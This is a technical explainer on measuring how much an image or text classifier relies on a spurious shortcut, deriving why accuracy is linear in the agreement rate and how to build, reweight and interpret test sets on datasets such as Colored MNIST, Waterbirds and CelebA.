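# Plotting and interpreting test accuracy as a spurious correlation varies

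## The question the curve answers, and a running example

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into cows and camels or news articles into real and fake. Its developers train it on labelled examples and then measure its accuracy, the share of new examples it gets right. High accuracy does not show how the program arrives at its answers. If nearly every cow in the photographs stands on grass, a classifier that responds only to the grass will do well on them but fail on photographs of cows on a beach. Researchers check for this by building test sets that differ in how often the background matches the animal, running the same classifier on all of them, and plotting accuracy against the rate of matching. The curve shows only how much this classifier's accuracy depends on the match.

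### Shortcuts, spurious correlations and distribution shift

Most test scores come from a random split. Developers shuffle one collection of examples, train on part of it and test on the rest, so both parts follow the same distribution. Apart from chance differences, every combination of input and label is equally common in each. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model later has to handle. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) distinguishes diversity shifts from correlation shifts. In a diversity shift, the new data come from a related but distinct domain, such as drawings instead of photographs of the same objects. In a correlation shift, the same objects and backgrounds reappear in different combinations.

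The cows and camels example comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Cows appear with grass because of where people take pictures, and that could change. The background in such a dataset is a shortcut, which is an attribute of the input that predicts the label in training but does not necessarily do so elsewhere. The core feature is the part of the input that the task is about, here the shape of the animal.

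Usage varies widely. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use "shortcut" for the decision rule that exploits such an attribute, not for the attribute itself. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no single formal definition. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that separate communities study the same failure under different names and mostly cite their own members.

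### Why one score is not enough

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In their training images, the stars always sat in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three score well on a random split, so a high score doesn't show which rule a network has learned. Their small network had learned location, which they discovered only when they moved the objects and its accuracy fell to chance.

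Real datasets have the same problem. Classifiers routinely score above 98% on a widely used corpus of real and fake news. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found that the name of one news agency appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Removing that name, the topic labels and the duplicate articles lowered the score by only about one point, because the publishers' house style still predicted the label. When Verma ran the trained models on an independently built collection of political claims, they ranked true claims against false ones barely better than chance (0.54 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance).

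That second test is damning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the shortcut. The other collection holds short claims instead of full articles, covers other subjects and takes its labels from another source, so we can't tell how much of the collapse comes from the shortcut. A cleaner test would change only how the shortcut relates to the label. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) states this condition formally. Each input is built from a shortcut S and content relevant to the label Y. The test distribution may differ from the training distribution only in P(S | Y), the probability of each shortcut value given the label. The proportions of the labels stay fixed, and so does the way the content depends on the label. The paper focuses on language models, where shortcuts include agreeing with the user and preferring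 option A in a multiple-choice question.

Under that condition, a difference in accuracy between two large test sets can come only from the changed link between shortcut and label. Such control is possible with coloured digits but rarely with photographs or news articles.

### Building Colored MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a two-class task with a shortcut whose strength they could set. Each image goes through these steps:

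1. Give it a preliminary label from the digit: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one that training and scoring use.
3. Pick a colour, red or green, according to the final label, and swap it for the other colour with probability p.
4. Paint the digit in that colour.

The order of the steps matters because colour depends on the final label, including its noise, rather than on the digit. For example, an image of a 3 has a preliminary label of 0, but one time in four the final label becomes 1, and the colour assigned in step 3 then usually matches the 1. When it does, colour predicts the label that counts as correct, while shape predicts the wrong one.

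Arjovsky and colleagues made two training sets, called environments, with p = 0.2 and p = 0.1, and one test set with p = 0.9. Papers on Colored MNIST usually state this flip probability. The agreement rate q = 1 − p is easier to read on a plot because it is the share of examples whose shortcut points to the correct label. The training sets have q = 0.8 and q = 0.9, and the test set has q = 0.1, so the link between colour and label is reversed in the test set. Readers comparing papers need to check which quantity each one reports, since 0.9 is the value of q for one training set and of p for the test set. Some papers use neither. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) plots the probability of label 0 given a red digit, which equals q when red is the colour that goes with 0 and the two labels are equally common.

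An example is aligned if its shortcut points to the correct label and conflicting if it points to a wrong one. The terms are short for "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting", from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). So q is the proportion of aligned examples, which is 90% in the second training set and 10% in the test set.

Colored MNIST is useful for learning to read a curve because it has only one shortcut and one core feature, so readers can work out by hand what a given rule should score. The task of reading red and green digits is artificial, and *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) calls the dataset over-simplistic. It offers an alternative that pairs four dog breeds with realistic backgrounds such as jungle and snow.

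### Why ordinary training favours colour

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimization, or ERM. A model's risk on a distribution is its average loss there, where loss is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. ERM pools the training examples from all environments and adjusts the model to minimize their average loss.

With the two environments pooled in equal parts, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. Shape agrees with it 75% of the time, because of the flips in step 2. A model that can use only one of them reaches a lower loss with colour. One might hope that a model with access to both would do better by combining them, but the arithmetic goes the other way. The colour swap in step 3 ignores the digit, so the proportions multiply:

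| Pooled training data | Colour right | Colour wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shape right | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Shape wrong | 21.25% | 3.75% |

The two rules give different answers only on the images where exactly one of them is right, about a third of the total. Only colour is right on 21.25% of all images, and only shape on 11.25%. The best possible combination therefore follows colour whenever the two disagree, so it gives the same answers as a model that uses colour alone. Shape still affects its confidence, which should be about 94% when the two cues agree and 65% when they conflict, but accuracy does not measure confidence. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the dataset to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and reaches the same conclusion. With the colour link reversed to p = 0.9, the ERM predictor is wrong 90% of the time.

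Ease of learning has a similar effect. Nam and colleagues used a different Colored MNIST, with ten digit classes and a colour tied to each. The correlation badly hurt the accuracy of networks trained to predict the digit. When they instead trained networks to predict the colour, with the digit as the misleading attribute, accuracy on balanced data stayed at 99.97%. They argue that a correlation does harm when the misleading attribute is easier to learn than the intended one.

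Arjovsky and colleagues built the dataset for invariant risk minimization (IRM). This method keeps the environments separate and looks for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Colour doesn't meet this requirement, because the right confidence in a colour-based answer is 80% in the first environment and 90% in the second, so no single classifier can be optimal in both. Shape meets it, because the right confidence in a shape-based answer is 75% in each environment.

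The practical version of IRM turns the requirement into a penalty. It multiplies the model's output by a dummy factor fixed at 1 and measures how steeply the risk in each environment would change if that factor moved. A colour-based model tuned to 85% confidence is overconfident in the first environment, where a smaller factor would lower the risk, and underconfident in the second, where a larger factor would. The penalty is therefore positive in both. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus a multiple of this penalty.

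IRM does not always work. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives examples of two-bit environments in which a practical version of IRM learns a worse predictor than ERM, and Ramé and colleagues cite benchmark studies in which IRM failed to improve on ERM once the experimenters restricted the tuning of its settings. The name of the training method is therefore no evidence that a model ignores colour, so somebody has to measure whether it does.

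### Two idealized curves

A model that uses only colour, and always predicts the label each colour usually had in training, is right on every aligned example and wrong on every conflicting one. Its accuracy therefore equals q at every value of q.

A model that uses only the digit's shape, and recognises it perfectly, is right whenever step 2 left the label unchanged. This happens 75% of the time regardless of colour, so the model's accuracy is 75% at every agreement rate. No model that relies on shape alone can do better, because a quarter of the labels contradict the digit.

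| Agreement rate q | Colour only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 75% |
| 0.1 (original test set) | 10% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.8 (first training set) | 80% | 75% |
| 0.9 (second training set) | 90% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 75% |

On new data that resemble either training set, the colour reader looks better than the other model. At q = 0.75 the two score the same. The original test set, at q = 0.1, separates them by a wide margin, but a single score there can also mislead, because a model that ignores its input and guesses at random gets 50% and beats the colour reader by 40 points. Telling the three models apart requires scores at several values of q, which show that the colour reader's accuracy rises with q while the other model's stays at 75% and the random guesser's stays at 50%.

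### From a table to a curve, and two kinds of sweep

The 2019 paper used a table instead of this plot. It listed two accuracies for each method, one for the training environments and one for the reversed test, and ERM's 87.4% and 17.1% were enough to show that it depended on colour. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) drew whole curves of accuracy and of risk. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) drew ten flip probabilities at random between 0 and 1 and kept only the worst accuracy, which covers the range but loses the shape of the curve. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) tested at three flip probabilities, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Full curves appear again in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), with dots marking accuracy on the training environments, and in *Spuriosity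 Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), where the correlation weakens from left to right, so the curve for a model that depends on colour slopes down instead of up.

All of these are test sweeps, in which the researchers train a model once and evaluate it on test distributions that differ in q. In a training sweep, the researchers instead vary the agreement rate in the training data, train a separate model at each rate, and score all the models on the same kind of test set. Nam and colleagues did this with 95% to 99.5% of the training examples aligned. Each point in a training sweep belongs to a different model, and the plot shows how strong a correlation has to be before training produces a model that depends on it. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) has a plot of this kind for Colored MNIST, in which accuracy falls as the correlation grows. In a test sweep with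 q on the horizontal axis, dependence on colour makes accuracy rise. Researchers may label the horizontal axis "spurious correlation" in both kinds of plot, so the reader has to check whether the label refers to the training data or the test data before interpreting the slope.

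## Why a fixed model gives a straight line

The colour reader and the shape reader in the idealized table both give straight lines on a plot of accuracy against q. Every other fixed model does too, however complicated it is, because of the way the test sets are mixed. A fixed model is one whose answer to an input does not depend on the other test inputs.

### The derivation

Let a be a model's accuracy on aligned examples and c its accuracy on conflicting ones. In a test set with agreement rate q, a share q of the examples is aligned, and the model gets a fraction a of those right. The remaining share, 1 − q, is conflicting, and the model gets a fraction c of those right. Adding the two contributions gives

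accuracy(q) = q·a + (1 − q)·c

The formula equals c + (a − c)·q. Its graph is a line from c at q = 0 to a at q = 1, so its slope is a − c.

A Colored MNIST classifier might use colour on the 40% of images with the thickest strokes and shape on the rest. If stroke thickness is unrelated to the label and the colour, the classifier gets all of the thick digits and 75% of the thin ones right on aligned images, so a = 40% + 45% = 85%. On conflicting images it gets every thick digit wrong but still gets 75% of the thin ones right, so c = 45%. Its accuracy is 81% at q = 0.9, 65% at q = 0.5 and 49% at q = 0.1. The slope is 40 points, compared with 100 for a classifier that uses only colour and 0 for one that uses only shape.

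### What has to stay the same

The formula treats a and c as constants, and that takes three conditions.

The model has to be fixed for the plot to be a straight line. *Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) derived the same kind of line for a different horizontal axis, the proportion of positive examples in the test data. The line joins a classifier's error rate on negatives, at the left edge, to its error rate on positives, at the right edge. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) notes that each decision threshold (the score above which a classifier answers "positive") has its own line. A developer who picks a new threshold for each proportion plots points from different lines, so the plot bends. A model that adjusts itself to each batch of test data can bend the plot in the same way.

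The kind of examples within each group must also stay the same. Raising q should add aligned examples without making them easier. A score on the training images therefore does not belong on the line. No classifier can have an expected accuracy above 85% on new images from the two pooled Colored MNIST environments, yet the ERM model of Arjovsky and colleagues scored 87.4% on its training images, presumably because it had memorized some of them. A line through that score and the 17.1% from the reversed test set reaches about 101% at q = 1.

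Finally, the class proportions have to stay the same. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, include this condition in their definition of the permitted test distributions, as do Matton and colleagues. Splitting the two groups by class shows why the condition is needed.

### Four groups behind two endpoints

A binary label and a binary shortcut make four groups. Let π be the share of class 1, let a₁ and c₁ be the model's accuracies on the aligned and conflicting examples of that class, and let a₀ and c₀ be the same for class 0. If both classes have agreement rate q, then

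accuracy(q) = q·[π·a₁ + (1 − π)·a₀] + (1 − q)·[π·c₁ + (1 − π)·c₀]

The bracketed terms are a and c. Each is an average over the classes, so it changes if π changes, even when the model's prediction for every image stays the same.

The example below uses Waterbirds, a standard dataset for this problem. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training data, 95% of each class has the matching background, while in the test data each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds. The group sizes below come from *ExMap* (2024), and the accuracies are invented.

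| Group | Type | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | aligned | 2,255 | 99% |
| Waterbird on water | aligned | 642 | 95% |
| Landbird on water | conflicting | 2,255 | 90% |
| Waterbird on land | conflicting | 642 | 60% |

Landbirds make up 78% of the images, so a = 98.1% and c = 83.4%. With equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, c would be 75%. If a researcher used 78% landbirds at q = 1 but let the share fall to 50% at q = 0, the plot would show a drop of 23 points. Eight of those points would come from the change in class proportions, not from a stronger response to the background.

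The two classes could also have different agreement rates, q₁ and q₀. Accuracy is then a flat surface over these two rates, and the usual sweep follows the diagonal where q₁ = q₀. The definitions used by Makar and colleagues and by Matton and colleagues allow any pair of rates. Researchers who build test sets by hand therefore need to set the rate within each class, because an overall rate of 0.5 could also come from two equally large classes, one fully aligned and the other fully conflicting.

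### What follows for a sweep

Sweeping q from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 takes eleven test sets, but under these conditions it gives no more information than the two numbers a and c. If the researcher draws a fresh sample for each test set, the points will scatter around the line because of sampling error. It is simpler to score every available example once, compute the accuracy in each group and draw the line from the formula.

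The average accuracy over all values of q, weighted equally, is (a + c)/2, which is also the accuracy at q = 0.5. For the thick-stroke classifier, this is 65%. The average is also the area under the accuracy line, so reporting both the area and the accuracy at q = 0.5 gives the same number twice. Drummond and Holte similarly observe that the area under a line in their plot is the expected cost if every position on the horizontal axis is equally likely.

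Some agreement rates are usually more likely than others, so Drummond and Holte weight each position on the axis by its probability. Because the plot is a straight line, the expected accuracy equals the accuracy at the mean of q. Suppose the thick-stroke classifier is equally likely to meet data with q = 0.9, where it scores 81%, or q = 0.3, where it scores 57%. Its expected accuracy is 69%, the same as if q were certain to be 0.6. The spread still matters to a user who needs at least 60% wherever the classifier runs, because it scores below that when q = 0.3.

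A user like that cares about the worst case, and a straight line reaches its lowest point at one end. If q could be anything, the worst accuracy is the smaller of a and c. If q is known to lie between 0.3 and 0.9, the worst accuracy is at 0.3 or 0.9, so only those two values need testing. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, looked for predictors with the best worst-case performance. They drew ten random flip probabilities for Colored MNIST and kept the lowest accuracy. For a model whose line slopes upward, that is the accuracy at the smallest q drawn. The smallest of ten draws between 0 and 1 is about 0.09 on average, so a pure colour reader would score about 9% when its true worst case is 0%. Two test sets, at q = 0 and q = 1, would have given the exact worst case.

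Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) prove the general version of the endpoint result in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*. When future data may be any mixture of given distributions, the worst mixture is always one of those distributions on its own. They also object to judging models by their worst case, because nobody expects an adversary to pick real test conditions. That objection seems right for most uses. A developer with a reasonable guess at the mean of q learns more about ordinary performance from the line's height at that mean than from its lower end.

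### Worst-group accuracy

Many papers on shortcuts report worst-group accuracy and draw no curve. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines worst-group accuracy as the lowest accuracy in any group, where a group is one combination of label and shortcut value. The survey also lists bias-conflicting accuracy, the accuracy on the conflicting groups only, which corresponds to c.

Worst-group accuracy can be lower than both ends of the line, because each end is an average over the classes. In the invented Waterbirds example, the lower end is at 83.4%, while accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, is 60%. Worst-group accuracy equals the lower end only if the model is equally accurate on both classes there. No value of q gives an accuracy of 60% in this example, because every test set in the sweep is 78% landbirds.

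The 60% in the table is borrowed from a real result. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds with ERM and measured 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% in the worst group. Their test set has evenly split backgrounds, so they computed the average by weighting each group's test accuracy by its share of the training data. That makes 97.3% a reading of the line at q = 0.95. (The invented accuracies give 97.4% there.)

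A reading so close to the right-hand end says little about the other end, because conflicting examples carry only 5% of the weight. If c fell by 20 points, the average would fall by one. Sagawa and colleagues also trained ERM models with a strong penalty on large weights, and others that they stopped after a single pass through the data:

| ERM training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy (q = 0.95) | Worst-group accuracy |
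|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Stopped after one pass | 93.8% | 6.7% |

The averages differ by 3.5 points and the worst groups by more than 53.

Their alternative to ERM, group distributionally robust optimization, trains a model to minimize the highest average loss in any group. The broader aim is good performance on every possible mixture of the groups, which the endpoint argument reduces to good performance on each of the four groups. The possible mixtures include test sets made up entirely of waterbirds on land. A sweep over q excludes such sets because it holds the class proportions fixed, so its worst case can look much milder.

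### From two environments to the whole line

The derivation relies only on accuracy being an average over examples. Risk is also an average, so it follows a straight line in q, from the risk on conflicting examples to the risk on aligned ones. AUROC, the ranking measure that Makar and colleagues plot, compares pairs of examples, so it doesn't necessarily give a straight line.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* makes the more general point that risk is linear in P(x, y), the probability of each pair of input and label. If one distribution is a mixture of two others, its risk is the same mixture of their risks. For two environments that differ only in q, such as the Colored MNIST training sets at 0.8 and 0.9, the difference in risk is 0.1 times the difference between the aligned and conflicting risks. If the two environments have equal risk, the aligned and conflicting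 risks must also be equal, and the line is flat down to q = 0. A model can therefore be trained for unseen environments by equalizing its risk across the training environments. The paper's main method, V-REx, does this by adding a multiple of the variance of the training risks to the ordinary loss.

The inference fails if the environments differ in anything else. If the labels in one of them are noisier, even a model that ignores the shortcut will have unequal risks, and training it to equalize them makes the model worse. The paper reports that V-REx does poorly in such cases and that IRM does better. A flat line also isn't enough to show what Makar and colleagues call risk invariance, which requires equal risk on every distribution they permit, including those where the two classes have different agreement rates. The aligned and conflicting risks would have to match within each class, but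 a line can also be flat because a rise in one class cancels a fall in the other.

Exact equality never occurs in practice, and small differences grow quickly with distance. Suppose a model scores 80% at q = 0.8 and 81% at q = 0.9. One point per 0.1 is a slope of ten points, so between q = 0.9 and q = 0.1 accuracy falls by eight points, to 73%. Written as a combination of the two known scores, the prediction is

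accuracy(0.1) = 8·accuracy(0.8) − 7·accuracy(0.9)

The weights add up to 1, but they are large and one is negative, so they magnify any error in the scores. Suppose the true accuracy were 80.5% in both environments, but one measurement was half a point too low and the other half a point too high. The true line would be flat, and the prediction of 73% would be 7.5 points too low. Sampling error can easily shift each score by half a point.

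Negative weights can also extrapolate beyond any possible dataset. A second method in the same paper, MM-REx, trains against the worst combination of the training risks and allows negative weights down to a chosen limit. Reaching q = 0.1 from these two environments requires a limit of −7. The same limit also allows eight times the second environment minus seven times the first, which corresponds to q = 1.6, or 160% aligned examples and −60% conflicting ones. The paper acknowledges that its combinations can include such impossible distributions.

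Between the endpoints, both weights are positive and add up to 1, so if a and c are each within half a point of the truth, every accuracy on the line is too. Conflicting examples are rare in data that resemble the training set, but a few hundred of them can give a more precise estimate of the left-hand end than a much larger test set at q = 0.9.

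## Building the test distributions

A sweep isolates a model's dependence on a shortcut only if the test sets differ in the agreement rate and in nothing else that affects accuracy. Building such sets takes five steps:

1. Name the shortcut and state which of its values points to which label.
2. Label the shortcut in every test example.
3. Choose what the agreement rate is a share of.
4. Choose what stays fixed while the rate changes.
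5. Generate new examples, resample existing ones or reweight them.

These steps are easy on Colored MNIST because the experimenter colors the digits and the two classes are nearly equal in size. Mistakes are more likely with photographs and medical images.

### Naming and labelling the shortcut

The pairing of shortcut values with labels must come from the training data, since that is where the model learned it. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, trained classifiers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to predict whether a face is labeled "attractive", with smiling as the shortcut. In their training set, no attractive face smiles and every other face does. In their test set, 56% of the attractive faces smile, against 44% of the rest, so the association is reversed. Under the training pairing, a smiling attractive face is a conflicting example, and the test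 set's agreement rate is 44%. Anyone who took the pairing from the test data would report 56% and draw the line with its slope reversed.

With more than two classes, a conflicting shortcut can point to any of several wrong labels, and which one it points to can affect accuracy. In the easy and hard versions of the dog-breed task by Lynch and colleagues, every test dog stands on a background that belonged to another breed in training, so q = 0 in both. The versions differ only in which breeds go with which backgrounds, yet the same kind of ERM-trained network scored 72% on one and 66% on the other. Lynch and colleagues offer no theoretical explanation for the gap. The number of classes also changes the value of q at which the shortcut carries no information. With four equally common breeds and conflicting backgrounds spread evenly over the wrong breeds, that value is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

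Errors in labelling the shortcut distort measured accuracy most in the rarest groups. If 5% of the shortcut labels are wrong in a set of 10,000 examples, of which 9,500 are aligned, the group marked "conflicting" will hold 475 truly conflicting examples and 475 aligned ones. A model that uses only the shortcut gets the conflicting ones wrong and the aligned ones right, so its measured accuracy on conflicting examples is 50% when the true figure is 0%. If aligned and conflicting examples were equally common, the same error rate would give a measured accuracy of 5%.

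Makar and colleagues ran into this problem when they built their own version of Waterbirds. Many of the water photographs were hard to tell from land because they showed a small pond that mostly reflected the surrounding trees. The team picked 200 clear land scenes and 300 clear water scenes, and made 19,000 backgrounds from them by rotating, zooming and changing the brightness. Researchers who can't replace their images can at least check the rare groups by hand.

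### What the agreement rate is a share of

An overall agreement rate can hide a strong correlation. Pal and colleagues also used CelebA to predict blond hair, with gender as the shortcut. Their test set contains 2,480 blond women, 180 blond men, 9,767 other women and 7,535 other men, so 20% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. Yet the aligned groups, blond women and non-blond men, make up 50% of the images, which suggests no correlation. This overall rate is the weighted average of a 93% agreement rate among blond people and a 44% rate among the rest.

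One remedy is to set P(shortcut | label), so that a share q of each class has the shortcut value that points to it. The class proportions can then stay the same throughout the sweep. The frequency of the shortcut can't, unless the classes are balanced. Suppose 30% of the examples are positive and shortcut value 1 points to the positive class. The share of examples with value 1 is

P(shortcut = 1) = 0.3·q + 0.7·(1 − q)

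This is 34% at q = 0.9 and 66% at q = 0.1.

That change can produce a slope by itself. For example, images with value 1 might be harder to classify, so that a model gets 70% of them right in both classes, compared with 90% of the images with value 0. The shortcut doesn't push the model's answers towards either label, but its accuracy falls from 83.2% at q = 0.9 to 76.8% at q = 0.1 because the harder images become more common. With equal classes, half of the images have value 1 at every q, and the slope disappears.

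The frequency of a feature can have a large effect on test accuracy. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) trained a network to tell cats from dogs in photographs, most tinted blue and some green, with no correlation between tint and animal. When they tinted all the test photographs green, accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They trace the drop to a less visible association between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels.

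The alternative is to set P(label | shortcut), so that a share q of the examples with each shortcut value has the label it points to. Now the class proportions change with q. If 25% of the examples have shortcut value 1, positives make up 30% of the data at q = 0.9, 50% at q = 0.5 and 70% at q = 0.1. Changing the frequency of the shortcut can't keep positives at 30% for any q between 0.3 and 0.7. At q = 0.5, for instance, half of the examples with each shortcut value are positive, so half of all examples must be positive.

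Another option is to hold both proportions fixed and let the agreement rate differ between the classes. This limits the range, as the last row of this table shows.

| What the researcher fixes | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% positives, same rate in each class | value 1 in 34% | value 1 in 50% | value 1 in 66% |
| Value 1 in 25%, same rate for each shortcut value | 30% positives | 50% positives | 70% positives |
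| 30% positives and value 1 in 30% | possible | possible | impossible (lowest q is 0.4) |

In the last row, the neutral point is q = 0.58, again not 0.5. At that value, the shortcut and label are independent and match only as often as expected by chance.

Balanced classes are the best choice for finding out whether a model uses a shortcut. If half of the examples are positive and half have each shortcut value, the two definitions give the same test sets and both proportions stay at 50%. However, this class mix may differ from the one in actual use. Researchers should therefore also report the accuracy in each of the four groups, so that readers can calculate the result for any other mix.

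### A chest X-ray test

Makar and colleagues define their permitted test distributions by changing P(shortcut | label) and keeping the class proportions fixed. But they describe their experiments using P(label | shortcut), which is also the horizontal axis of their bird plots. The difference matters in their chest X-ray test, where the task is to distinguish patients with pneumonia from those with no findings and the shortcut is the patient's sex.

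They removed many women without pneumonia from the training data, so that 90% of the remaining women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. Patients with pneumonia made up 30% of the data. These figures imply that a quarter of the training patients were women, and that the agreement rates differed between the classes, with women making up 75% of the patients with pneumonia and men 96% of those without.

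For the shifted test set, the paper gives P(Y = 1 | V = 1) = P(Y = 0 | V = 0) = 0.5, where Y = 1 means pneumonia and V = 1 means female. Taken literally, this means that half of the women and half of the men have pneumonia, so positives make up 50% of the test set, compared with 30% in training. Neither the paper nor its appendix states the test set's class proportions. The 0.5 may have been shorthand for "sex and pneumonia are independent", but with 30% positives the two probabilities would then be 0.3 and 0.7.

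Their conclusions hold under either reading because they measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive above a random negative, which doesn't depend on how many positives there are. The AUROC of their own method fell from 0.85 to 0.75 under the shift, and a change in class proportions alone can't have caused that. Accuracy would have been more misleading because it can change with class proportions. A model that gets 90% of negatives and 60% of positives right, whatever the patient's sex, scores 81% with 30% positives and 75% with 50%. A reader could mistake that six-point drop for dependence on sex.

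A formula from the same paper avoids the problem. Makar and colleagues use it to weight training examples, but it works equally well for test data. The weight of an example with label y and shortcut value v is

u(y, v) = P(y)·P(v) / P(y, v)

It makes label and shortcut independent without changing how common either is. Applied to test data with the same proportions as their training set, it gives these weights:

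| Group | Share before | Weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with pneumonia | 22.5% | 0.33 | 7.5% |
| Women without | 2.5% | 7 | 17.5% |
| Men with pneumonia | 7.5% | 3 | 22.5% |
| Men without | 67.5% | 0.78 | 52.5% |

Afterwards 30% of the patients still have pneumonia and 25% are still women, but now 30% of each sex has pneumonia.

### Generating, resampling and reweighting

The same idea produces a test set at any agreement rate. Divide the share a group should have by the share it has in the available data, and give every example in the group that weight. Suppose there are 2,000 test images, 500 in each of the four combinations of label and shortcut. Each group has 25% of the data. At q = 0.9, each aligned group should have 45% and each conflicting group 5%, so aligned images get weight 0.45 / 0.25 = 1.8 and conflicting images get 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. The thick-stroke classifier,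 with 85% accuracy on aligned images and 45% on conflicting ones, then scores

(1,000 × 1.8 × 0.85 + 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.45) / 2,000 = 81%

which is the value on its line at q = 0.9.

Reweighting uses every image at every q and adds no random scatter from drawing new samples, so it is the natural choice for a fixed model, but it can't fill an empty group. The validation set that Pal and colleagues used for Waterbirds has 467 landbirds on land, 133 waterbirds on water and no other combinations, so no weights can move it away from q = 1. Nearly empty groups are also a problem. To reach q = 0.1 on their blond-hair test set with the class proportions fixed, each of the 180 blond men needs a weight of about 13, and together they count for 12% of the result.

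Resampling builds a new test set by drawing different numbers of images from each group. For q = 0.9, a researcher could keep all 1,000 aligned images and draw 56 from each conflicting group, which discards 888 of the 2,000 images. Resampling is still worth doing when the model's predictions depend on the other images in the batch, because weights applied afterwards don't change which images are in the batch. It is also useful when the evaluation software doesn't accept weights.

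Both methods use whatever examples each group already contains. If the few blond men in a collection were mostly photographed in poor light, accuracy on that group would reflect the lighting as well as the shortcut. Generating the images can avoid this problem. An experimenter who colors the same digit once in red and once in green gets an aligned and a conflicting example with identical shapes, and can fill all four groups equally.

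Realistic images are harder to control. Lynch and colleagues wrote prompts that combined a breed and a background with a fur colour, a pose and a time of day, and gave them to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Stable Diffusion sometimes left out the dog, so they captioned each image with a second model and discarded those whose captions lacked important words such as "dog". They collected 3,168 images for each combination they used. A filter like this could introduce a new difference between groups. If the captioning model often misses dogs in the jungle, the dogs in the jungle images that pass will be unusually visible. Comparing the groups' rejection rates is an easy way to check for this problem.

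### How the cause of the correlation limits the choice

A researcher can hold anything fixed in an artificial test set, but whether the result resembles data the model could encounter depends on why the shortcut and the label were correlated. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) made versions of Colored MNIST in which this correlation had different causes, and compared ERM and IRM on them.

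In the original version, the label causes the shortcut, because the experimenter chooses the colour after looking at the final label. Similarly, a chest drain appears on an X-ray because doctors have already diagnosed and treated the patient. A change in treatment would alter P(shortcut | label) without changing the number of sick patients. Keeping the class proportions and the contents of each group fixed is therefore realistic here.

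The shortcut and the label may also share a common cause. For example, a hospital may have both an unusual scanner and unusually sick patients, so that the look of the image predicts disease. A new hospital would probably differ in its share of sick patients as well as in its agreement rate. A sweep with fixed class proportions still isolates the effect of the shortcut, but it doesn't predict accuracy at the new hospital.

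A more serious difficulty arises in the common-cause dataset of Ahuja and colleagues, where the random flip that corrupts a quarter of the labels also influences the colour. If the two digit classes are equally common, colour alone does not predict the final label, and q is 0.5 in both training environments and in the test set. But colour is correlated with whether a label has been flipped. In the first training environment, 75% of the green images have a flipped label, compared with 4% in the test set. A model that sees both shape and colour can exploit this correlation, and ERM trained on 60,000 images misclassified 68% of the test images. The contents of the four groups had changed between training and test, so reweighting the groups could not have reproduced the shift, and a sweep over q would have missed it.

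The third cause is selection. Ahuja and colleagues coloured digits at random and then discarded some of them. For training they kept most of the digits whose colour matched the label and few of the others, and for the test set they did the opposite. The agreement rates were 0.9 and 0.8 in training and 0.1 in the test set. These are the same rates as in the original version, but the outcomes were far apart:

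| Cause of the correlation | Test q | ERM test error | IRM test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label produces colour | 0.1 | 72% | 33% |
| Selection | 0.1 | 8% | 10% |

The selected dataset has no label noise, so shape always gives the right answer and colour adds no information. Two papers can therefore report the same agreement rates on "Colored MNIST" but use tasks of very different difficulty, if only one of their datasets has label noise.

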